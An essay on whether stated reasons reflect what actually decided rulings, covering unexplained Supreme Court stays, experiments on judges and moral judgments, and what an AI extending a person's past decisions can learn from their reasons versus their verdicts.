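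On June 6 the Supreme Court stayed the injunction. Its order lists the four factors a court considers before granting a stay: whether the applicant is likely to succeed, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would harm others, and where the public interest lies. The Court said that these factors favoured a stay and that the team could have access "under the present circumstances", but it did not explain how any factor applied.

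The law professor Steve Vladeck (2026), in *220. Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent*, points out that the government had given three very different grounds for expecting to win. It argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the concrete injury that anyone needs in order to sue in a federal court. It argued that there had been no "final agency action", which a plaintiff needs in order to challenge an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. And it argued that the access was lawful. (The Privacy Act lets an agency show records to employees who need them for their work.)

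The ruling would apply to different cases depending on which ground the Court accepted. The table shows what would follow in three imaginary later suits if the Court had accepted only the ground heading each column. Each suit differs from the original only in the fact described.

| Later suit | No standing | No final agency action | Access lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team at another agency has no need for the records | government wins | government wins | open |
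| The agency grants access through a formal published rule | government wins | open | government wins |
| The team has passed the records to outsiders | open | government wins | open |

Every row has at least one "open", so a judge who has only the order cannot be sure of the result in any of the three suits.

The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, had an easier question because it was reviewing the same injunction that the Supreme Court had stayed. On April 10, 2026, the full court of 15 judges voted nine to six to set the injunction aside. Six of the nine thought the stay required this result. The other three, Judges Heytens, Diaz and Harris, did not say whether the stay was binding. They held that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, because a court could later award damages or order the team to destroy the data. The six dissenters thought the stay did not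 require the court to set the injunction aside.

Judge Richardson argued that the stay was binding even though, as he conceded, the order "doesn't tell us why". The Supreme Court could grant the stay only if the government was likely to win the appeal. To keep an injunction, plaintiffs must meet every part of a four-part test, so the Court must have thought that they probably failed at least one part. The parties, the issues and the injunction were all the same, so the answer had to be too. The judges could simply cite the order or reach the same result on their own grounds, but they could not uphold the injunction. Richardson also drew from *Boyle* a general rule that interim orders bind lower courts in similar cases at the preliminary stage, but not in a final judgment.

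Judge Wilkinson agreed about this appeal, which he called the "legal and factual twin" of the case that the Supreme Court had decided. But he thought the judges did not need to decide the broader question of whether an interim order should always bind courts in separate cases with arguably similar facts.

This reasoning is sound if nothing has changed, because the Supreme Court's reasons, whatever they were, would apply again. Judges King and Wynn both replied that something had changed.

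King pointed to facts that the Supreme Court had not known when it granted the stay. In January 2026 the Social Security Administration admitted that it had given the trial judge false information. DOGE staff had shared agency data through an outside company's server, and one of them had signed an agreement with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. The nine judges in the majority replied that an appeals court must review the record the trial judge had when she ruled.

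Whether the corrections should have mattered depends partly on the Supreme Court's reason for its ruling, which the judges could not determine from the order. If the Court thought there had been no final agency action, evidence that the team misused data would hardly affect the ruling. If it thought the access was lawful because the team was doing ordinary agency work under the agency's supervision, the corrections directly undermined the ruling.

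In Wynn's view, the stay and the appeal raised different questions. A court that grants a stay predicts how an appeal will end, whereas the Fourth Circuit had to decide the appeal. The Supreme Court also considers whether it is likely to take the case, and it may be planning to change the law, while a lower court must apply the law as it stands. The order itself provided for the appeal to go ahead, which would have had little point if the stay had already settled it. Wynn accepted that a stay can be "a strong signal", but he wrote of an interim order that "without reasoning, its reach extends no further than its result".

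Nine of the judges, though not the same nine who set the injunction aside, held that the plaintiffs had standing. Heytens compared the plaintiffs to a patient whose psychiatrist hands the patient's private journal to the office janitor. Vladeck observes that this holding contradicts the Supreme Court's stay if the Court granted it because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Nobody outside the Court can say whether the Fourth Circuit followed the stay on this point or defied it.

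The judges' views of the stay also matched their views of the injunction. King would have upheld the injunction, and he noted that none of the colleagues who thought the stay binding would have done so even without the stay. Vladeck adds that the six judges on one side were all Republican appointees and the six on the other were all Democratic appointees. This doesn't prove that anyone read the order to suit a prior opinion, but when an order gives no reasons, little in it could correct a reader who does.

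### What the later opinions revealed

A second group of cases allows a better comparison, because several courts interpreted the same unexplained orders before the Supreme Court explained its view of the law. Temporary Protected Status lets people from countries struck by war or disaster live and work in the United States. In 2025 the Trump administration ended it for Venezuelans, and a trial judge in California blocked the termination. The Supreme Court twice stayed that judge's rulings. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), the first stay came without explanation and the second "contained no substantive reasoning".

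The administration then ended the status for other countries, and the appeals courts disagreed about what the Venezuelan stays implied. The Ninth Circuit followed the stays in a case about Nepal, Honduras and Nicaragua because both sides claimed harms similar to those in the Venezuelan litigation. The government quoted that ruling in *Doe v. Noem* (2026), its application to the Supreme Court in the Syrian case. The Second Circuit had refused to follow the stays for Syria. It pointed to differences between the cases and held that unexplained stays were "not dispositive", SCOTUSblog reports. The government's Solicitor General complained that lower courts had "brushed aside" the stays, according to Courthouse News. The D.C. Circuit also refused, over one dissent, to let the government end the status for Haiti. In its subsequent application in *Trump v. Miot* (2026), the government counted two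 appeals courts on each side.

The Supreme Court gave its explanation on June 25, 2026, in *Mullin v. Doe*, which dealt with Syria and Haiti together. The statute forbids judicial review of "any determination" about ending a country's status. By six votes to three, the Court read this to cover the steps leading to a decision as well as the decision itself, which barred every claim not based on the Constitution. The Court also found that the Haitians were unlikely to prove their one constitutional claim, that the decision was racially motivated.

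The courts that had followed the silent stays therefore reached the same result as *Mullin*. But the Ninth Circuit had compared harms, while *Mullin* rested on the bar to judicial review. The justices recalled that the government had made that bar its first argument when it asked for the Venezuelan stays, but they did not say that they had granted the stays for that reason. *Mullin* was also a ruling about temporary relief, though it followed full argument.

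*Mullin* also guides more cases than the stays did, and more precisely. A judge with a case about Burma or Ethiopia can now tell that a complaint about poor consultation between agencies will fail, whatever its merits, and that the Court left open whether the statute also bars constitutional claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other pending challenges for this reason. Two unexplained orders had left four appeals courts evenly divided over much the same issues.

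The dismissal cases began with *Wilcox*, an order that gave brief reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes what followed. A trial judge reinstated Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump had removed from the Federal Trade Commission. The D.C. Circuit refused to stay that ruling, saying the government had "no likelihood of success" because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same commission. The Supreme Court granted a stay, heard the case, and on June 29, 2026 overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three, finding that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power".

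The D.C. Circuit's ruling failed as a prediction. A court that took the reason in *Wilcox* and asked only whether the commission exercises considerable executive power would have predicted better. But the D.C. Circuit was not free to reason that way, because *Humphrey's Executor* was still in force and directly on point.

The sentence in *Wilcox* about the Federal Reserve proved accurate too. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the law protecting the bank's governors from dismissal without cause. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court relied on the bank's "distinct historical tradition", a phrase it had used in *Wilcox* 13 months earlier. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes *Cook* as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the official argue her case. If *Wilcox*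 had given no reasons, readers would have had to guess whether the Federal Reserve's governors would lose their protection. The prediction may have held partly because judges dislike contradicting what they have written. If so, a stated reason is useful even if it was not the judges' only reason.

### The case for silence

The Court's defenders argue first that it often lacks time to explain its rulings. Wilkinson wrote that when lower courts' rulings are chaotic, the Supreme Court cannot wait for full briefing and a long opinion before it acts. Vladeck, though a critic, accepts that the Court cannot always write an opinion. But a useful explanation can be short, and time is not always so limited. The reasons in *Wilcox* that proved so informative took a few sentences, and the Social Security stay came five weeks after the Fourth Circuit had refused one.

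Standard wording can even leave readers unsure of the outcome. In September 2026 the Court stayed a trial judge's order about Missouri's congressional map. Vladeck (2026), in *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays*, describes widespread confusion over what the Court had put on hold and whether the litigation was over. He finds at least four standard formulas for stays that all mean basically the same thing.

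Kavanaugh has given a more principled defence. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), he warned that a written opinion at an early stage can have a "lock-in effect". Lower courts treat the justices' first impression as settled law, and the Supreme Court doesn't see how different courts would have handled the question. A wrong reason given in haste could do more damage than giving no reason, just as an agent can go wrong by trusting a mistaken explanation from the law firm partner.

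This defence works only if lower courts give the unexplained order little force outside its own case. If they must follow it in every similar case, as Richardson holds, the court's first impression binds them, and they can't examine the reasoning behind it. A court that wants to remain free to change its mind could also write a short opinion and label it provisional, as Kavanaugh did in *Milligan*.

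Kavanaugh and Wilkinson also value uniformity. Years can pass before the Supreme Court finally rules on a major policy, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) Kavanaugh argued that the country needs one answer in the meantime. A stay provides one for the policy in dispute but may not for similar policies, as the split over protected status showed. Vladeck asks what uniform national rule the Social Security stay produced, and it is hard to name one.

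The remaining argument for rulings without reasons is that judges may agree on a result and on nothing else. Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized" and argues that people who leave the deeper questions alone show respect for one another and keep room to change their minds. But the judges he mostly has in mind do give reasons. They state a narrow ground they can all accept and leave out the theory behind it. His argument therefore supports short, modest opinions better than orders without reasons.

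Sometimes judges don't share even a narrow ground for a ruling. Suppose three judges consider the government's three arguments in the Social Security case, and the plaintiffs must win on all three issues to keep their injunction.

| | Do the plaintiffs have standing? | Was there final agency action? | Was the access unlawful? | Should the injunction stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | no | yes | yes | no |
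| Judge B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

All three judges vote against the injunction, each on a different ground. Yet a majority sides with the plaintiffs on every issue, so a court that voted issue by issue would keep the injunction in place. The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this pattern, which scholars call the doctrinal paradox. A joint opinion that gave any single ground would misreport two of the three votes, as it would with the law firm's three partners.

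Something similar can happen in one judge's reasoning. Suppose she gives the plaintiffs a 75 per cent chance on each of the three issues and treats the issues as independent. Their chance of winning all three is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent. She can reasonably expect the government to win, although she thinks it would probably lose on any single issue. Richardson defends this kind of calculation, but nine of his colleagues rejected the suggestion that trial judges should assign a probability to each issue and multiply the results.

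In such cases the bare verdict avoids a false statement, but it doesn't show how the judges would vote next time. If new plaintiffs proved a concrete injury, Judge A would side with them, but the government would still win two to one. If they also challenged a formal published rule, Judge B would join A and the plaintiffs would win.

The Fourth Circuit judges disagreed in much this way and published their separate reasons. Nine found that the plaintiffs had standing and nine found no irreparable harm, but only Heytens, Diaz and Harris held both views. Later plaintiffs can see from the opinions that proving irreparable harm might win over those three judges, who would form a majority with the six dissenters.

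## Do the reasons people give match what decided the matter?

In the Social Security case, the Fourth Circuit's judges gave legal reasons for their views on the stay, and each judge's view on the stay matched that judge's view of the injunction. Their opinions alone can't show whether the reasons led to the conclusions or followed them. An experiment can give better evidence, because the experimenter can change one fact, keep the rest the same and see whether the verdicts change.

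### A general's appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports such an experiment with 32 US federal judges. Each had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting the crimes of an allied armed group in Bosnia. He had supplied the group with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was killing civilians. Even the prosecution accepted that he must go free if aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. If the law does not require this, the conviction stands.

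The researchers randomly varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a decision that defined aiding and abetting as specifically directed help, though only in passing. Others received one that rejected this requirement after a long discussion, though on somewhat different facts. The defendant was a general whose character had no bearing on what aiding and abetting means. In one version he was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other he was a Serbian nationalist whose "only regret about the war" was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.

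The study's *Online Appendix* prints each judge's decision and reasons. The decisions add up as follows.

| Version of the case | Convictions upheld |
|---|---|
| Unlikeable defendant | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Likeable defendant | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Precedent favouring conviction | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Precedent favouring acquittal | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The defendant's character made a difference of about 45 percentage points. The precedent had almost no effect, and the small effect it had was in the opposite direction from the one it supported. Yet 20 of the 32 judges discussed the precedent in their reasons, and none gave the defendant's character as a ground. One mentioned his remorse but dismissed it. Law professors who read a description of the experiment had expected the precedent to matter more.

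Predicting each verdict from the precedent would have got 16 of the 32 right, no better than tossing a coin. The rule "uphold the conviction if the defendant is unlikeable" would have got 23 right. A system trained only on these verdicts could easily learn that rule, and nothing in its data would indicate that the judges might object to it.

The written reasons show how the law left judges room to choose. Nine judges discussed the precedent favouring acquittal, and seven of them declined to follow it, mostly because its definition was a passing remark. Eleven discussed the precedent favouring conviction, and eight followed it. One of the eight conceded that it too was a passing remark and proposed turning the remark into law. Two judges who had the likeable defendant agreed that the law does not require specific direction, but cleared him because his help had contributed too little to the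 crimes, which his own lawyers had not argued. Each of these arguments is respectable legal reasoning, and someone who read only one opinion would have no reason to suspect it.

The reasons also made it possible to correct errors in the recorded verdicts. Three judges entered a decision to overturn the conviction but wrote reasons for upholding it, so they had probably pressed the wrong button. These mistakes would have gone unnoticed if the judges had given only verdicts. Correcting them leaves a gap of 40 points between the two defendants.

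The experiment doesn't show which judges were moved by sympathy, because each judge saw only one defendant, and some who freed the likeable general would surely have freed the other too. It does show that the opinions, taken together, leave out something that influenced the decisions.

### Larger samples, and a country where judges may not cite cases

The effect of sympathy was smaller in a later study. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, analysed decisions on the same appeal by 299 judges from seven countries, including most of the original Americans. Judges upheld the unlikeable defendant's conviction nine percentage points more often (p = 0.06, so a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 17 if character made no difference). The Americans were a tenth of the sample, but their gap of about 45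 points accounts for nearly half of the nine. On that rough calculation, the gap in the other six countries was about five points.

Precedent had no clear effect either. Judges given a weak precedent for acquittal upheld convictions five percentage points less often than those given a precedent for conviction, and judges given a strong precedent for acquittal did so six points less often. Either difference could easily be due to chance, even though the strong precedent was the tribunal's own decision in the case on which the appeal was modelled. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the differences were 10 and 11 points. Citing a reason may therefore be some sign that it influenced the judge, but the sample is too small to establish this. An example number in the sentencing instructions did have an effect, as judges who read an example of 40 years tended to impose longer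 sentences than those who read an example of 10.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an ordinary car-accident case. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions and no evidence that sympathy did. The original figure of 45 points therefore probably overstates how much a likeable party usually gains. The finding that the law judges cite has only a weak influence on their decisions has held up better.

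Spamann and colleagues allow that precedent can matter, noting that every American court has followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. They suspect that it matters little when no earlier case directly addresses the question. Those are also the cases in which a later reader most needs the opinion to be accurate.

Chinese judges showed the reverse of the American result. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite ordinary past decisions as the basis of a judgment, and in surveys most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays little or no role in their work. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the general's appeal to 48 Chinese judges. Of those given the strong precedent for acquittal, 60 per cent overturned the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those given the other two precedents. Only 29 per cent of all the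 judges mentioned the precedent.

The American judges cited a reason that barely affected their decisions, and many of the Chinese judges left out a reason that did affect theirs. In both countries, the opinions resemble what the profession allows judges to say. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences* therefore calls judicial opinions "at least problematic" as evidence of how judges think.

### The same appeal before a language model

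In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the American experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 of the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students, like GPT-4o, followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was.

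Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt told it to consider sympathy, but neither approach worked. GPT-4o's answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another language model drafted and Posner and Saran edited. In a 2026 sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 decided Klerman and Spamann's car-accident case and reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges had done so in about half of their decisions.

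A model that simply follows whichever precedent it receives departs from the judges' verdicts and, often, from their written reasons as well. Most of the American judges who discussed the precedent for acquittal explained why it did not bind them. A model that had learned from their opinions might have picked up the distinction between a court's holding and its passing remarks, which is a large part of what the judges wrote about.

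*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 study of criminal sentencing, uses a different standard, the average sentence that a group of judges imposed. Every model it tested deviated less from that average than the judges did. This is limited evidence of fidelity, because individual judges' sentences vary widely around the average. A model can stay closer to it by always choosing a middling sentence, without matching how any one judge decides.

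All these comparisons depend on a choice about what the AI should copy. In their written reasons, the judges treat the general's character as irrelevant, but it affects their verdicts. An AI that extends their rulings to a new defendant must follow either the reasons or the verdicts. Posner and Saran lean towards the verdicts. They argue that experienced judges are presumably better at the job than students, so the judges' departures from strict rules may be a good way to avoid unjust results. In a comment they added to the model-drafted summary, they doubt that strict application of rules is desirable in many cases.

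### Principles that people follow but cannot state

Judges have professional motives to write tidy opinions. Ordinary people answering an anonymous questionnaire have fewer such motives, but they also leave out reasons that influenced their answers.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles: people might judge harm to be worse if someone causes it by acting instead of failing to act, intends it as a means instead of foreseeing it as a side effect, or touches the victim. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one of these respects. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body slows it so that five people further along the track survive. Frank pushes the man in front of the boxcar himself, which adds contact. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto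 a side track and also drops a man there. The man's death saves nobody, so it is a side effect.

On a website, 332 people rated how permissible each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. The researchers then showed people up to five pairs on which their own ratings had followed a principle and asked them to explain the difference. The table gives the results for 526 explanations. An explanation can count in more than one row.

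| The explanation | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave a reason that fits the person's ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| gave a reason that does not fit them | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| expressed doubt about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| blamed a slip or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

People could usually explain why acting seemed worse than failing to act, but seldom why intended harm seemed worse than harm as a side effect. Some said they had pressed the wrong button. A few of them may have been right, but real slips would have been equally common for every kind of judgment. Instead, this excuse and invented facts together were almost twice as common per judgment for intention and physical contact as for action.

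The ratings may explain part of the difficulty. In five of the six pairs that tested intention, the average difference was at most half a point on the seven-point scale. Some people who rated one story slightly higher may have had no settled view, so "there is no difference" would have been an honest answer. But the gaps between the three principles remained when Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the difference in each pair.

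The 81 per cent does not show that people had reasoned from the action principle when they made their ratings. They saw the two stories side by side and could have worked out the difference afterwards. For someone extending their judgments to new cases, a reason worked out afterwards is just as useful as one they had in mind all along, provided it correctly identifies what their verdicts depend on.

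In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) examined the intention principle alone in a large web survey and again found that people's judgments followed a principle that many of them did not give in their justifications. The reliability of stated reasons thus depends on the kind of rule behind the judgment. People often fail to state a rule about what somebody meant to bring about, though they may be able to state one about who acted.

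### The siblings on holiday

The best-known study of people who cannot give reasons for their verdicts is an unpublished one from 2000. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first 80 per cent of the students said that this was not all right. An interviewer then challenged each reason they gave, for example by pointing out the contraception to a student who worried about a disabled child. By the end only 32 per cent said that it was all right, and many of the rest admitted that they could not say why it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people reach moral verdicts through feeling and use reasoning afterwards to defend them.

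Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the students had reasons, which the interviewer had wrongly dismissed. Readers told that nobody suffers may not believe it, and they may think that taking such a risk is wrong even if it turns out well. Others may hold that incest is wrong in itself, which is a reason even if no further reason supports it. Royzman and colleagues therefore asked people whether they accepted that the siblings would come to no harm, and whether they thought that breaking a moral norm for pleasure could be wrong without harm. Only 14 people had neither kind of supporting reason. Three of them disapproved of the siblings, and only one, 1.9 per cent of the whole sample, held on to the disapproval in the stubborn way that Haidt had described.

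A weakness of this reply is that people may agree with a reason a researcher offers even if they didn't rely on it when they made their judgment. McHugh and colleagues argued in 2020 that a reason should count only if people can also state it themselves and apply it consistently to other cases. By that test, dumbfounding was more common again.

The two interpretations can give different answers when someone extends the verdict to a new case. Suppose that another pair of siblings are elderly, so pregnancy is impossible. Some of the students should object less if their concern was a risk they did not believe the original story had removed, but not if they simply reject incest. An interviewer who writes down "no reason given" in both cases loses a distinction the students had drawn.

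### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic argument that people often don't know why they decided as they did. In one of their studies, shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. The pairs were identical, but the one on the far right won 40 per cent of the choices and the one on the far left won 12 per cent. Shoppers explained their choices by praising the knit or the weave. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had played any part.

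Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using common theories about why people like things, much as an onlooker would. If so, many stated reasons give an AI little information it could not have guessed. Stated reasons may still help when several common theories fit a case, as with the law firm partner who could have refused because of secrecy, authority or the channel.

Critics have raised several objections to the stockings study. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that no shopper could have noticed the effect, because it appears only when someone compares many shoppers. The same objection applies to the general's appeal, in which each judge met only one defendant. People who fail to report an influence they had no chance to detect have not necessarily misreported their own thoughts. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly accurately what they are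 attending to while they work on a task, but much less accurately when they explain themselves later. Newell and Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have gone along the row from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected the result only through the order of comparison, and a shopper who talked about quality would have described her thinking honestly.

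Work on choice blindness answers some of these objections, because the experimenters know that the stated reason cannot be right. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of those trials. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

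The two researchers found much the same with moral opinions. In a 2012 study with Thomas Strandberg, 160 people marked on a form how far they agreed with moral statements. The researchers then used hidden glue on the clipboard to swap two of the statements for their opposites, so that someone who had opposed a practice now appeared to favour it. When the participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked.

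These experiments show that a fluent and specific reason can be false. They don't show how often people give false reasons for choices that nobody has tampered with. A reason that misdescribes one decision may also help to predict the next. In later studies, Johansson and Hall found that people who had defended a face they had rejected were more likely to choose it in a second round.

### What a faulty reason does to the next case

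The failures differ in how much harm they do to someone who relies on the record.

| Failure | Example | Effect on an agent that trusts the record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | People who could not say why intended harm seemed worse | It is left with the bare verdict and knows that the reason is absent |
| Incomplete | Chinese judges who followed a precedent without mentioning it | It overlooks a fact that would change the outcome |
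| False | People who praised the earrings on a face they had rejected | It extends the verdict to the wrong cases, with no warning |
| Acceptable to say but not operative | American judges who discussed precedent and not the general's character | It mispredicts the next verdict, but may act as the judges would want |

A missing reason is the least dangerous because readers can see the gap. A record could keep such gaps visible by letting people write "I don't know why", which is what 22 per cent of the explanations about intention amounted to. Requiring a reason removes that option and encourages people to make one up.

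A stated reason can be accurate but incomplete. Chinese judges who wrote about the statute may well have cared about it, but problems arise when the agent treats the stated grounds as the only ones. In the partner's case, the statement that nothing else counted sharply narrowed the possible rules, but this is the statement people are least able to vouch for. A judge who truthfully says she considered the precedent is poorly placed to know whether anything else influenced her.

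The American judges' opinions are the hard case. They forecast verdicts badly, and it isn't obvious that the verdicts deserve to be copied.

### What rulers say, or what they do

To decide a new case as the person who ruled on earlier ones would have, we need to specify when that person would be deciding and in what state of mind. A judge might rule one way on a sympathetic general after 55 minutes with the file, and another way after learning how her colleagues had treated the two defendants. Philosophers call a judgment that a person still holds after this sort of reflection a considered judgment.

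Even when a judge's stated reason is not what decided the case, it is arguably often the better guide to how she would want an AI to decide new ones. Asked to instruct an AI, she would tell it what she wrote in her opinion, for example that knowledge of the crimes is enough. Hardly any judge would tell it to be lenient to war criminals who seem nice. The example number in the sentencing study is a clearer case, since nobody would want a machine to add years to a sentence because the instructions happened to mention 40. An AI that learned only from the verdicts would reproduce both influences. If it also learned from the reasons, it would have some evidence that the judges did not consider either influence a valid basis for a decision.

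People sometimes reject a factor that influenced their judgment once they recognize it. In the study by Cushman and colleagues, many participants could describe the role of physical contact in their judgments but would not defend it. One admitted having been "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man.

But people may also disown a principle worth keeping. Participants denied the moral relevance of intention slightly more often than that of contact, yet many moral philosophers defend the distinction between intended harm and side effects as the doctrine of double effect. A person's failure to state a principle is weak evidence that the principle is bad. Posner and Saran argue similarly about experienced judges. A judge may believe that remorse ought to count but be unable to say so in an opinion about the meaning of a statute. Her silence would then reflect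 the rules of her profession rather than her considered view.

When a person's reason doesn't match her verdict, showing her the mismatch and seeing which one she gives up is more informative than asking whether she stands by the reason. Choice blindness shows that people will stand by the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier. If she keeps the reason and changes the verdict, the reason was the better record of her judgment, whereas looking for another reason to support the same verdict suggests that the verdict was the better record. None of the experiments with judges included this step.

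Suppose the law firm partner wrote "no authority" when in truth the daughter's rude e-mail had annoyed him. When she returns with proof of her authority, he would presumably be embarrassed to have the agent refuse her again on his behalf, so the agent should follow his written reason. Now suppose the client's request for secrecy had moved him instead. Once shown the difference, he would say that the request still stands, and the agent should follow the request. His written reason is equally inaccurate in both cases, which differ only in how he would react to his real reason.

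Whether GPT-4o's insensitivity to sympathy is a defect also depends on the purpose of the extension. A lawyer preparing the general's appeal needs to predict what the judges will do, and the American results suggest that she should have her client express regret. For her, the insensitivity is a defect. It may be an advantage for someone who lets an AI decide in the judges' place and wants rulings that the judges would be willing to sign.

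## Does having to give reasons change the ruling?

The American judges who decided the general's appeal entered their verdicts first and wrote their reasons afterwards. Liu (2016) notes in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* that this order kept them from revising a verdict they found hard to justify. Judges ordinarily can revise. When they can't write a sound argument for the result they intended, they say that the opinion "won't write", and they sometimes change the result. Asking someone to give reasons for a ruling may therefore change the ruling.

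### Schauer and Mansfield

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer offered an explanation for this in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons". He argued that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Someone who refuses a request because it came by ordinary e-mail has taken a position on every request that comes by ordinary e-mail. Giving the reason also commits the person to it, at least provisionally. When a similar request arrives, others can fairly expect the same answer or an explanation for the difference.

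Suppose the law firm partner starts to write that the agent must not tell the daughter about the loan because she used ordinary e-mail, but then remembers that he sends other clients their account details by ordinary e-mail every day. He must change that practice or find another reason, and if he can't find one, he may decide that the agent should tell her. If he had only needed to say "no", he wouldn't have noticed the inconsistency.

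A judge who commits to last year's reason may decide this year's case worse than she would have decided it afresh. Schauer accepts this. In his later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, he defends the formal side of law while describing it as "somewhat resistant to always doing the right thing in the particular case". He also warned in a 2006 article, "Do Cases Make Bad Law?", that a judge who states a general rule with one vivid dispute in front of her may wrongly take that dispute as typical.

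In a well-known story, the new governor of a West Indian island asked Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century English judge, how to apply the law. Mansfield told him to decide promptly and never explain: "Your decisions may be right, but your reasons are sure to be wrong." The quotation site WIST (2021) traces the story to an 1867 book. Mansfield died in 1793, so he may never have said it.

Mansfield's advice still suits a person with sound instincts and little practice in explaining them. A bad reason could mislead anyone who later relied on it, and could also lead the governor to abandon a good decision. When a decision conflicts with the available reasons, Schauer's argument favours reconsidering the decision, while Mansfield's favours keeping it and giving no reasons. Which advice is better depends on how people's first reactions compare with the reasons they can state, and that probably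 varies with the kind of decision.

### Judges who wrote before they decided

Liu, who also worked on the Chinese version of the general's appeal, tested how writing affected serving judges in Zhejiang province. In one case, a poor man was taking his pregnant wife to hospital on his motorcycle after her waters broke. He hit another man, who spent 56 days in hospital and lost a lot of income. According to Liu, the law required full compensation, while sympathy favoured a smaller award.

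All the judges gave both a verdict and reasons, on separate screens, and Liu varied only the order. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 of 37 (65 per cent) awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of 44 (32 per cent) of those who gave the verdict first. Their average award was also higher, at about 183,000 yuan against about 138,000, but they reported less confidence in their decisions, averaging 56 per cent against 69 per cent. Liu suggests that the judges who gave the verdict first had used their reasons to persuade themselves that they were right.

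*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018) reports a second set of experiments, with 145 judges. The numbers here come from the earlier version in Liu's dissertation. The judges read a case in which three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them and hits the motorcycle, and one of the men dies. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond lawful self-defence and, if so, how long she should spend in prison. Some of them also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which a separate trial would deal with. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence.

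| Procedure | Average sentence, no mention of a bribe | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons first and waiting a compulsory minute each reduced the gap by about three quarters. Each group had only about 24 judges. The reduction from writing was only marginally significant, and the reduction from waiting fell just short of marginal significance.

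Liu also gave the judges a theft case in which some defendants had a recent conviction, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. The judges added roughly a year for it under all three procedures. Writing seems to have reduced the influence of a fact the judges knew they should ignore, but not the influence of one they were supposed to count.

In a much larger experiment, giving reasons hardly changed ordinary citizens' political opinions. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the United Kingdom about issues such as the top rate of income tax and transgender rights. Half of them wrote down their reasons before choosing a position. They typically spent 69 seconds on an issue before answering, while the rest spent 6. Yet on average their positions were no further left or right than those of the other half,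 and no closer together.

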